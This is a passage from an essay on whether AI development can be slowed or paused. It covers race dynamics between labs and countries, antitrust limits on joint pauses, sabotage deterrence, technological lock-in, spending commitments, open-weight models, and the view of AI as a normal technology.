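Samuel Hammond, the policy analyst who predicted daily frontier models, wrote in the summer of 2026 that the US companies closest to automating AI research feel "locked into a prisoners dilemma" with one another and, to a lesser extent, with China. He wants an industry consortium, modelled on agreements under the Defense Production Act, to enforce coordinated delays under a narrow antitrust exemption. He would deal with China only after the American companies had solved the problem among themselves.

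The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denied that this competition is a prisoner's dilemma. In a separate post quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab. He argued that if one person or lab stops, stopping becomes easier and "more peer-compatible" for the rest. He added that his conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is, and that recent events had shown a lot of danger.

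In terms of the worked example, Irving thinks p and q are large enough for a company to gain by pausing alone. He also argues that one company's choice can change another's, which the example leaves out. This can't happen in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, but in a stag hunt a public stop can raise a rival's confidence above the 58% it needs. A public stop may also make researchers at the other companies less willing to carry on.

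Hammond was describing how the companies feel, so he and Irving could both be right. Companies that wrongly believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma will race even though they would all prefer to stop and could safely do so. Mowshowitz did not yet agree that stopping alone was rational, but he was much less sure of his position than he had been two weeks earlier. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in was too short to test whether rivals would follow.

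### Is it an arms race?

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) makes a more general case against the racing assumption by comparing three games. In the arms race, a player loses 1 unit by building weapons, and a player with more weapons than the other takes 10 units from them, so building is always the better choice. In the "suicide race", everyone loses 10 units if anyone builds, so building is never worthwhile. In the third game, which falls between these two, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything. A player who builds alone can expect to lose 1 unit, while a player who does nothing as the other builds loses 10. If both build, each can expect to lose 6. The best choice is to do whatever the other player does, as in a stag hunt.

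With Grace's payoffs, the game is an arms race if the chance of destruction is below 45% and a stag hunt if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, nobody should build. Few people at AI companies put the risk as high as 45%, so with these numbers most of them would race. But she made the numbers up to illustrate the argument, and the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the payoffs reflected that, a much smaller risk would turn the arms race into a stag hunt.

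Grace also built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and some of its safety work helps the other side. In one example, AI built without any safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival puts no effort into safety. Your best choice in the model is still to put all your effort into safety, even though this cuts your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. Half the value of your safety work carries over to the rival, and a win by a fairly safe rival is better than an unsafe win of your own. The result depends on the rival using your research, and Grace accepts that it might not. She claims only that it is far from obvious whether a player should speed up or slow down.

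Scott Alexander doubts that winning an AI race would give a country a decisive advantage. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he argues that developing electricity, cars or computers first made some inventors rich but hardly changed the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has all three. He thinks a lead in AI would be decisive only if AI improved itself so fast that a country six months behind suddenly faced a rival with fusion power and starships. In that case, he argues, nobody would have time to make the AI safe, so winning would not help.

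This argument is a good reply to people who call AI an ordinary technology and also say that America must beat China to it. But it doesn't address a middle case, in which AI research runs two or three times faster than before. That would not produce starships overnight, but a few months' lead could still matter in cyberwarfare. The argument also applies better to countries than to companies. Henry Ford had a reason to build cars before his competitors even though doing so would not let him rule the world.

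### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

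A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e = 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, winning depends more on skill than on cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then has the same chance of winning, 1/n. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se. But the team also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

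s = μ/(en)

or when s = 1, if the formula gives a larger number. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

The result changes when teams know more. If each knows only its own capability, strong teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the team in second place. It chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is the lead, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

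| μ | e | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Adding teams never reduces the risk when no team knows any team's capability, or when every team knows all of them. When each team knows only its own, extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters a lot, as in the bottom two rows. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. The race is always safest when no team knows any capability, a result Armstrong and colleagues call the curse of too much information.

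AI companies today are closest to the case where everyone knows everyone's capabilities, because they publish test scores and outsiders compare them. In this model, knowing how good each team's AI is raises the risk. That doesn't make secrecy safer in general, because rivals considering a pause need to know whether the others have really stopped. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that without revealing how capable anyone's AI is.

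The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score, and that the race has one winner. If nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe at any speed, even a large lead won't protect anyone unless the leader uses it to stop.

### How close are the rivals?

If the leader's caution depends on its lead, close competitors make that caution harder to sustain. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that three to five US companies had been able to build frontier or near-frontier models, and that one Chinese company now could too. In July 2026 Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap. Hammond wrote that summer of a "narrow window" for defenders to prepare for open-weight versions of Mythos, the Anthropic model that had found security flaws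 nobody had noticed for nearly two decades.

Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long". None of the writers cited here measured the lead, but they agree that it is short compared with the time a careful slowdown might need. Open-weight models also limit what the leader can achieve by stopping, because anyone can keep building on them.

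We can't tell from a small gap what followers would do if the leader stopped. They may be close because they are equally good at research, or because they copy. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI researcher Max Harms calls the copying a "slipstream", after the area of reduced drag behind a fast vehicle. Researchers take ideas to new jobs or talk at parties, companies publish some results, and spies steal others. Harms expects these effects to keep rivals close, whereas in the scenario he is reviewing, the leader pulls away by using its own best models for research.

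If much of the followers' progress comes from copying the leader's ideas, they should slow down as they catch up with a leader that has stopped. Harms does not draw this conclusion, and expects that if either America or China stopped and rolled back its models, the other would overtake it. He also notes that OpenAI was once the clear leader and no longer is, so followers can evidently overtake a leader. If both America and China paused, he thinks people opposed to the pause would take models to other countries and resume development there. He concludes that only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that getting one would be extremely hard.

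There is no good evidence yet on how much followers slow down when a leader does. The size of that slowdown determines how long a leader can pause before losing its position. Suppose a company works at twice its rivals' pace for six months and then stops. If its rivals continue at their old pace, they need another six months to make up the ground it gained. Faster research could therefore give the leader more time to pause, unless its discoveries leak and let rivals catch up sooner.

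### Can companies legally agree to slow down?

Anthropic's original answer to competition was to make companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called this a "race to the top" and said he had become convinced that it was not enough. He wanted a slowdown to give safety work time to keep up. The other company heads publicly supported it, which soon led to a lawsuit.

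Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026), they say the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay and the other company heads endorsed it.

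The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to the Associated Press, to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Huamani (2026), in a longer version of the same news story, reports that they object to the "shortcut" of replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. They also trace the coordination to the July letter in which AI company employees asked for help to slow development.

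Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. A court may decide that public statements of support don't amount to an agreement, but a pause with binding terms would be much easier to challenge in court.

Felstead explains why a joint pause might violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they treat some kinds, such as deals to limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. A joint pause looks very much like a deal to limit output. Even if a court did weigh benefits and harms, it might not count safety as a benefit. The Supreme Court once rejected a professional association's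 argument that competitive bidding between engineers would endanger the public.

He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low, but its rivals have little confidence that it will. Formal commitments and inspections would provide that confidence, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists. Even a company that might win such a case after years in court could decide that joining a pause isn't worth the risk of triple damages.

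Felstead noted that if Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring. But he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

### The same problem between countries

No American law can make Chinese developers stop. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry rejected the essay, a response Stan (2026) summarised in the headline *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A country will find it hard to accept an offer of mutual restraint that comes with measures meant to keep it behind. The ministry's reaction is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to equal terms.

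Grace points out that the usual argument about China can be reversed. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to accept. The United States could make the same proposal if China is held back only by fear of the United States, so each government may be waiting for the other to make an offer that both would accept.

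Amodei does not want America to pause AI development before its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still favoured a slower pace but called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. A week later, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Betz (2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two positions are consistent if he thinks nobody can currently verify such a freeze.

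Lifland and his colleagues, who want a pause followed by an international agreement, see the pause partly as a way to show China that America is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing. This is Irving's argument applied to countries, with the option to resume if nobody follows. America would lose at most the part of its lead that it used up while waiting. If that lead is only a few months, as some people think, there would be little time to negotiate a treaty, which is a strong reason to start the talks before the pause.

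### Deterrence by sabotage

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang have also proposed a way to hold countries back without trust or a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and Mowshowitz examines it in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. Training a superintelligence would need huge data centres that are hard to hide. A rival that saw one country getting close could bribe or plant insiders, launch cyberattacks or, in the extreme, fire missiles at the data centres. If every country expects this, none has much to gain by trying to build one.

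Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a rough version of this situation exists by default. They want governments to make it more stable by building data centres far from cities, agreeing on which projects are acceptable, and allowing AI-assisted inspections. They would also restrict the spread of advanced chips and model weights, so that only a few countries need deterring.

In the worked example, if we ignore the risk of an accident, racing alone earns 4 and pausing earns 3. If sabotage and its aftermath would reduce the racer's payoff by 5, racing stops being worthwhile once the racer thinks the chance of an attack is above 20%. Deterrence depends on what the racer believes, so even a rival that is fully prepared to attack won't deter a racer who thinks it is bluffing.

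Mowshowitz's main objection is that governments may not believe the threat even if it is real. To believe it, every government would have to take superintelligence seriously, know that its rivals did too, and expect them to risk a war over it. He notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a bomb is far easier to recognise than the last stage before superintelligence. A government that isn't sure whether a rival has reached that stage will be tempted to wait.

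He also doubts that limited sabotage would work well. Developers keep backups, and both human saboteurs and cyberattacks may become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and the checking. Missile strikes would be more reliable but could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect well-funded sabotage to delay a project by months, and Mowshowitz isn't sure even a delay of that length would achieve much.

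## How do technologies become locked in, and is this happening to AI?

Even if every rival agreed to stop, each would lose what it had invested in AI, and its customers would lose tools they rely on. The third premise of the bobsled view is that these losses grow until nobody will accept them. Economists and historians have studied this process in older technologies. Their main idea is path dependence, which means that early events affect which outcomes remain likely later.

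Railways are a simple example. The rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart on more than half of the world's lines because the engineer George Stephenson had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle in England. The economic historian Douglas Puffert writes in *Path Dependence* that most engineers would have preferred a broader track. The width has outlasted all of the original equipment because new track and trains have to fit those already in use.

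### Arthur's model of adoption

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance can decide which technology wins. He developed his model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the best-known version in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because experience leads to better versions.

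Suppose B's fans value B by 10 more than A when neither has any users, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a technology's value. If A has a users and B has b users, a B fan chooses A when

0.5 × (a − b) > 10

so once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even B's fans choose A. Every later user then widens the lead, and B never gets another customer. If A's fans are just as attached to A, the same thing happens in reverse once B leads by more than 20. Until then, A's lead rises by one whenever an A fan arrives and falls by one whenever a B fan does, like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game. It eventually crosses one of the two limits, on average after 441 users. Someone who knew everything about the users' tastes, but not their order of arrival, could not predict the winner.

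Reversing lock-in becomes more expensive with each new user. When A leads by 21, a subsidy of just over 0.5 would persuade the next B fan to choose B instead of A. When A leads by 100, the subsidy must exceed 40 for a B fan and 60 for an A fan. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily reverse lock-in.

In the model, lock-in occurs only if each technology's value keeps rising as more people adopt it. If the value levels off, competing technologies can share the market. If adoption makes a technology more expensive, as with hydroelectric power once the best dam sites are taken, early chance events average out and the final market shares are predictable. AI has some of both features, since more use brings in experience and revenue but also raises the price of chips and electricity.

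### The QWERTY dispute

The economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In the late 1860s Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, built a typewriter whose metal arms jammed if a typist struck keys in quick succession. He rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and mechanics at the Remington company finished the layout in 1873. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival companies were soon selling typewriters without the arms that jammed. One rival layout, the Ideal, put ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words in the home row, where the typist's fingers rest. But by the middle of the 1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

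David attributed the lock-in to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. A typist's training had to match the machine, so each new QWERTY typist gave employers a reason to buy QWERTY machines, and each new machine gave students a reason to learn QWERTY. Manufacturers could cheaply rearrange their keys, but typists could not easily relearn, so the manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David thought people were still typing more slowly than they could as a result. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard, patented in the 1930s, gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

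*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, examines the Navy study of the Dvorak keyboard. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 who received more QWERTY training gained 28%. But the Navy's researchers compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

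A more careful study in the 1950s, done for the agency that buys the US government's equipment, favored QWERTY over Dvorak. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. With further practice, they improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of similar skill. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that if the Navy's figures were right, employers with large typing pools had for decades ignored an investment that would have returned 2,200% a year.

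They make a strong case that Dvorak was never much better than QWERTY, but they are less convincing about how QWERTY won. They suggest that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves but, as Puffert notes, give no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. David, by contrast, showed that independent instructors were teaching QWERTY. QWERTY may well have become the standard by chance, without leaving anyone since much worse off.

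Other evidence also suggests that bad lock-in is rarer than the theory allows. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in which markets never stayed with an inferior product. A laboratory market leaves out the years of training that David thought decisive, so the experiment is stronger evidence against Arthur's general mechanism than against David's history. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, still blame David's article for spreading misconceptions about the keyboard.

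### Harmless and remediable lock-in

The keyboard dispute produced a distinction between three kinds of lock-in, which matters more for AI than the keyboard does. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis call lock-in harmless if the chosen path is as good as any other. They call it regrettable if people later discover a better path that they could not have known about when they chose, and remediable if people stay where they are despite knowing of a better path that they could reach for less than it is worth. They think remediable lock-in is very rare, because anyone who could end it would make money by doing so.

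One of Arthur's own examples illustrates their point. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and 0.1 more for each earlier adopter, while technology B is worth 4 to its first user and 0.3 more for each earlier adopter. The first user picks A, and so does everyone after. With 100 users, A produces a total value of 1,495, but B would have produced 1,885. Someone who owned B and knew these numbers could pay the first 20 users a total of about 63 to choose B. After that, B would attract users without a subsidy, and the owner could recover the money by charging these later users.

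Puffert replies that companies rarely know such numbers for a new technology. David had already argued that lock-in can happen before anyone learns what each path is worth. This is more likely the faster a technology spreads, so the short reaction time that worries people about AI also weakens the case for Liebowitz and Margolis's optimism.

### Technological momentum

In *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of electric power, the historian Thomas Hughes argued that a large technology gains momentum as it spreads (summarised in Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, 2020). Engineers learn its methods, factories make its parts, banks lend against it, and universities and government agencies organise themselves around it. The people involved then have reasons to keep the system growing in the same direction.

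Hughes did not think momentum made a technological system unstoppable. In a mid-1980s interview, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he said that technology has "a tremendous momentum", but he also described how Britain resisted large power networks for many years. People there valued their local governments, which the networks would have cut across. London ended up with dozens of small stations, and its industry suffered while Chicago's grew rapidly. Britain eventually built a national grid anyway. This is evidence that a society can slow a valuable technology for a long time, but also that it may stop resisting when it sees others getting rich.

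Technological systems can also lose momentum. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) adds later stages to Hughes's account, in which people challenge a mature system and it may shrink, as American electric streetcars did. Hughes thought it took something as large as a war to break a system's momentum, though other historians also credit regulation and social movements.

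Hughes's theory supports the version of the bobsled view in which stopping AI gets harder every year. It does not imply a date after which stopping is impossible.

### Switching is different from doing without

Path dependence explains why one design beats another, but it is less useful for judging whether a society can do without the technology altogether. In Arthur's model, users whose old machines have worn out must replace them with A or B, and cannot choose to go without. David likewise asked why people type on QWERTY keyboards, and assumed that they would type.

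Applied directly to AI, the theory suggests that steering the technology toward a different design could be harder than pausing work on it, though the bobsled view treats steering as the easy part. Today's leading companies build similar kinds of models on similar chips, and their engineers have learned to work that way. A safer but unfamiliar kind of AI would start with few users, few experts and little software, like B when A is far ahead.

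Giving up a technology also differs from replacing it. If everyone moves from A to a better B together, everyone gains, and the only problem is coordination. If everyone gives up a useful technology, each user loses something, so they need a reason that outweighs the loss, such as a danger to people who do not use it. Liebowitz and Margolis describe how the owner of B can profit from a switch by subsidising the first users and charging later ones. Nobody owns "no AI" or can charge for it, so any subsidy would have to come from governments or charities.

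Living without a technology can also get worse over time. In *Momentum*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg describes how, as people in the United States bought cars, developers built distant suburbs and cities dismantled their public transport. A family that then gave up its car could not go back to its earlier life, because the trolleys had gone and the shops had moved. AI would become locked in like this if organisations shut down whatever they used before it.

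Belief can add to lock-in. David noted that a system can win just because buyers expect it to. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that even if technology does not drive history, it matters that powerful people believe it does. An investor who is sure that nobody can stop AI will fund it more readily, which makes it harder to stop.

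### Money spent and money promised

In a securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. In May, Anthropic (2026) had announced that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year and that investors had just put in another $65 billion. The commitments equal about 19 years of revenue at the May rate. If they fall due evenly over ten years, Anthropic will owe about $90 billion a year, nearly twice that revenue. It has to keep growing to pay this, which it can hardly do if its models fall behind its competitors'. Such commitments are the most direct financial obstacle to a company slowing down or pausing alone.

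Some of the commitments may be easier to leave than one would expect from the total. Anthropic has a large contract to rent computing power from SpaceX's xAI division, a competitor. According to PitchBook (2026), a research firm for investors, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, but this assumes Anthropic would replace the chips rather than give them up. Other contracts may be stricter.

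During a pause in training, companies could still use their rented chips to run existing models for paying customers. If a government ordered all companies to pause, none would lose customers to a rival with a newer model. But they would still owe money for capacity they had ordered in the hope of growth, and shareholders, lenders, suppliers or taxpayers would have to bear that loss. A government can choose who bears it, as governments do when they rescue or close banks. Reversing AI would cost the companies much more, because they would also lose the revenue from existing models.

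Money already spent has a different effect from money promised. It gives the owner of a data centre a reason to keep running it, but no reason to build another or to train a stronger model. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $2 billion a year to run, and brings in $3 billion a year for five years. It never recovers its construction cost, so the owner should not have built it. But once it exists, the owner is $1 billion a year better off running it than closing it. This makes reversal harder because it keeps existing AI in use.

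Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, because it lasts only as long as the equipment. Companies generally write off AI chips over about five or six years, and newer chips can make them uneconomic sooner. When the chips in the example wear out after five years, the owner has to decide again whether to invest. If new chips cost $6 billion and the data centre would earn $5 billion after running costs over the next five years, replacing them would lose money.

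If chips last five years and a company's stock is evenly spread in age, the company has to replace a fifth of them every year to keep the stock the same size. A government that blocked all new sales would therefore remove 40% of the stock within two years without closing any data centres. Real stocks would shrink more slowly at first, because companies have been buying more chips every year and most of them are fairly new. Even so, the short life of chips makes AI easier to slow than railways or power grids, whose owners can keep using them for decades. Data centre buildings and power lines also last for decades, but they can serve other purposes.

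AI has the same need for new equipment to fit the old that preserved Stephenson's track width. A lot of AI software runs best on Nvidia chips, so a company replacing its chips has a good reason to buy from Nvidia again. That locks customers into a supplier, but it doesn't force them to buy more chips.

### Users, armed forces and lost skills

Anthropic's May announcement describes large companies around the world using its model Claude in their "core operations". The version published by GIC (2026), a Singaporean state fund that invested in Anthropic, includes a statement that Claude is "increasingly indispensable". This is weak evidence, because people selling shares in a company benefit from calling its product indispensable. When the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June, customers could still use older models or switch to other companies, and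 nobody has yet tested how they would manage without any AI models.

If organisations do depend on Claude, that is a reason not to withdraw existing models, and it grows stronger as they get rid of the staff and systems they had before. It is only a weak reason not to slow or pause the development of new models. A bank that relies on the 2026 version could keep using it while Anthropic paused work on the 2027 version, and most users would only go without an improvement they have never had.

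Cybersecurity is an exception. A company defending its network needs tools that match its attackers', so if attackers keep getting better AI, last year's model may no longer protect it. Armed forces have the same problem, because how much AI an army needs depends on how much its enemies have. This makes it harder for one country to pause alone, but it is much less of an obstacle to a joint pause that each country can verify. Withdrawing AI already used in weapons and intelligence work would be harder still, because a government could hide the software it kept.

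People can also lose the skills they would need to go back. In David's story, typists had learned a skill that was expensive to replace. With AI, the danger is that people stop learning, as with the software teams Lemmer-Webber describes, who can no longer maintain their own code. Suppose careers in a profession last 40 years, and it stops training newcomers because AI does the junior work. About 2.5% of its skilled members retire each year, so after ten years a quarter have gone, and the youngest who remain have ten years' experience. Restarting would be slow, since the profession would also have to rebuild its training. Skills may disappear faster than this if practising members stop using them.

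For the first few years, then, a society could still withdraw AI from that profession with moderate difficulty. After a generation, withdrawal might take decades, or nobody might be left to teach the lost skills. A government could still pause the development of stronger models. Lost skills in AI research would affect such a pause the most. If companies no longer employed people who understood how their models worked, they could still halt training, but they would have trouble judging when it was safe to start again.

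### The industry's political influence

Political influence can block attempts to slow, pause or reverse a technology because it acts on the people who would have to order them. This is why Hughes included businesses, government agencies and professional societies in a system's momentum. Feenberg estimates that about 20% of the French economy depends on the car industry, which began with small numbers of luxury and racing vehicles. A government that wants to restrict such an industry faces opposition from its workers, suppliers and investors as well as its owners. Feenberg adds that Western governments usually began to regulate large systems only after those systems had grown.

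AI companies are now rich enough to have this kind of political influence. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Once pension funds and small savers own part of the industry, a pause that cuts share prices will hurt many more voters. Political influence raises C(t), the burden of stopping, and lowers W(t), the burden that those in power will accept.

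Still, financial interests do not always favour faster development. The heads of the leading companies endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, which will make it harder for them to persuade legislators that restraint is absurd. Other interests can also organise against the industry. In Hughes's history, British local authorities blocked large power networks for years to defend their own position.

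### Knowledge and open-weight models

AI development cannot be fully reversed, because researchers have published the basic methods and thousands of engineers know how to use them. But training a model also requires chips and electricity, so a government that controls those can slow or pause development even if every method is public. If it lost control of the chips, the pause might not last long, because developers would still know the methods and could start again from where they stopped.

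Open-weight models are harder to withdraw because most of the expensive work is already done. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Every copy works as well as the original. The developer can delete its own file, and a court can order websites to remove theirs, but neither can find the copies on private drives in other countries. The developer also can't switch the model off or correct it, because users don't connect to its computers. Users with modest resources can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

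Even after a model's weights are published, hardware limits who can run it. Users need enough fast memory to hold the weights and run the model at a useful speed. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and serving millions of people takes a data centre. Smaller models run on a laptop but are less capable. A published model also stays the same unless someone pays to train it further, so defenders have time to study it and prepare for what it can do.

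The law also limits use. If a government banned a particular open-weight model, hospitals, banks and cloud companies would mostly obey, and the model would largely disappear from ordinary business. But criminals and hostile governments would keep their copies. The ban would remove many of the benefits and leave some of the worst risks, which is a good reason not to impose it.

Once a model's weights are published, withdrawing them is practically impossible, but developers can still slow or pause work on the next model. Published weights do make a pause harder to design, because training an existing model further costs much less than building one from scratch. A pause that covered only new models would be easy to get around, so regulators would also have to cover large runs of further training.

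The deadline version of the bobsled view is right about each of these models, because a developer can publish private weights at any time but cannot make them private again afterwards. However, this deadline applies to one model at a time, so the developer and its government can decide again with each new model. A government could also require companies to keep a model private for a year or two while outsiders test it, and would lose only the benefits of having it sooner.

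### Could a financial crash slow AI?

All this spending also means that investors could slow AI without anyone deciding that it should slow, which is a different reply to the bobsled view. AI companies are spending money they expect to earn later. If customers want less AI than the companies have planned for, lenders will demand higher interest, suppliers will want payment in advance, and companies will cancel whatever orders they can. A smaller shortfall in demand is enough to start this when commitments are larger, so the $895 billion that makes it hard for Anthropic to slow down voluntarily also makes it more vulnerable to being forced to slow down.

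A crash would probably slow progress without stopping it. By Tadepalli's formula for software progress, halving a company's research chips while keeping its staff would cut the pace by about 27%, and halving both would cut it by half. But creditors of bankrupt companies would sell the chips, perhaps very cheaply, to richer companies or governments. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, other firms bought unused fibre-optic cable for a fraction of what it had cost to lay, and the internet kept growing. Chips lose their value much faster than cable, so AI would benefit less from such sales if the slump lasted several years.

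The possibility of a crash counts against the idea that AI development drives itself, because it shows that the work depends on people continuing to pay for it. It is much weaker evidence that people can slow AI when they want to, because nobody chooses when a crash happens, and it could come long before or long after any danger. A crash would also hurt safety research, which earns little and may be among the first things a struggling company cuts. A government worried about unemployment might subsidise the industry or drop planned regulation to revive it.

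A crash would, however, make a deliberate slowdown easier for a while. Companies would have cancelled many of their orders, so a limit on new data centres would disrupt fewer plans, and investors would already have taken much of the loss. A government that wanted such a limit would do best to have the law ready before the crash, since the next boom would make a slowdown harder again.

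## Does slow adoption leave time to change course?

People come to depend on a technology gradually, as they use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect this to take decades with AI. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but gave institutions time to adapt. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

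*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. If so, society can steer AI by deciding how hospitals, courts and banks use it, and the speed of research matters less. This is an unusual reply to the bobsled view because it works even if nobody can stop AI development. The guide says its argument would hold even if AI improved itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, where a better design can't remove them.

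### From a new method to a changed organisation

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological progress into four stages. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | A code editor with built-in AI | AI that can do a task often can't do it reliably |
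| Adoption | People start using the products | Individuals create simple apps | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and habits change | Software tailored to each person | Companies have to reorganise and legislators have to act |

Slow adoption also holds back innovation, because developers learn from how their products fail in use. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example compares chess with driving. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It became better than any human in three hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect more useful data. But that loop took over two decades. Unlike a lost game of chess, a bad turn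 can kill someone, so developers could expand the driving only a little in each round.

Hospitals have the same problem. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. AI also lacks knowledge that organisations never write down, such as how a particular office actually works. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to learn much of this only by working in those organisations.

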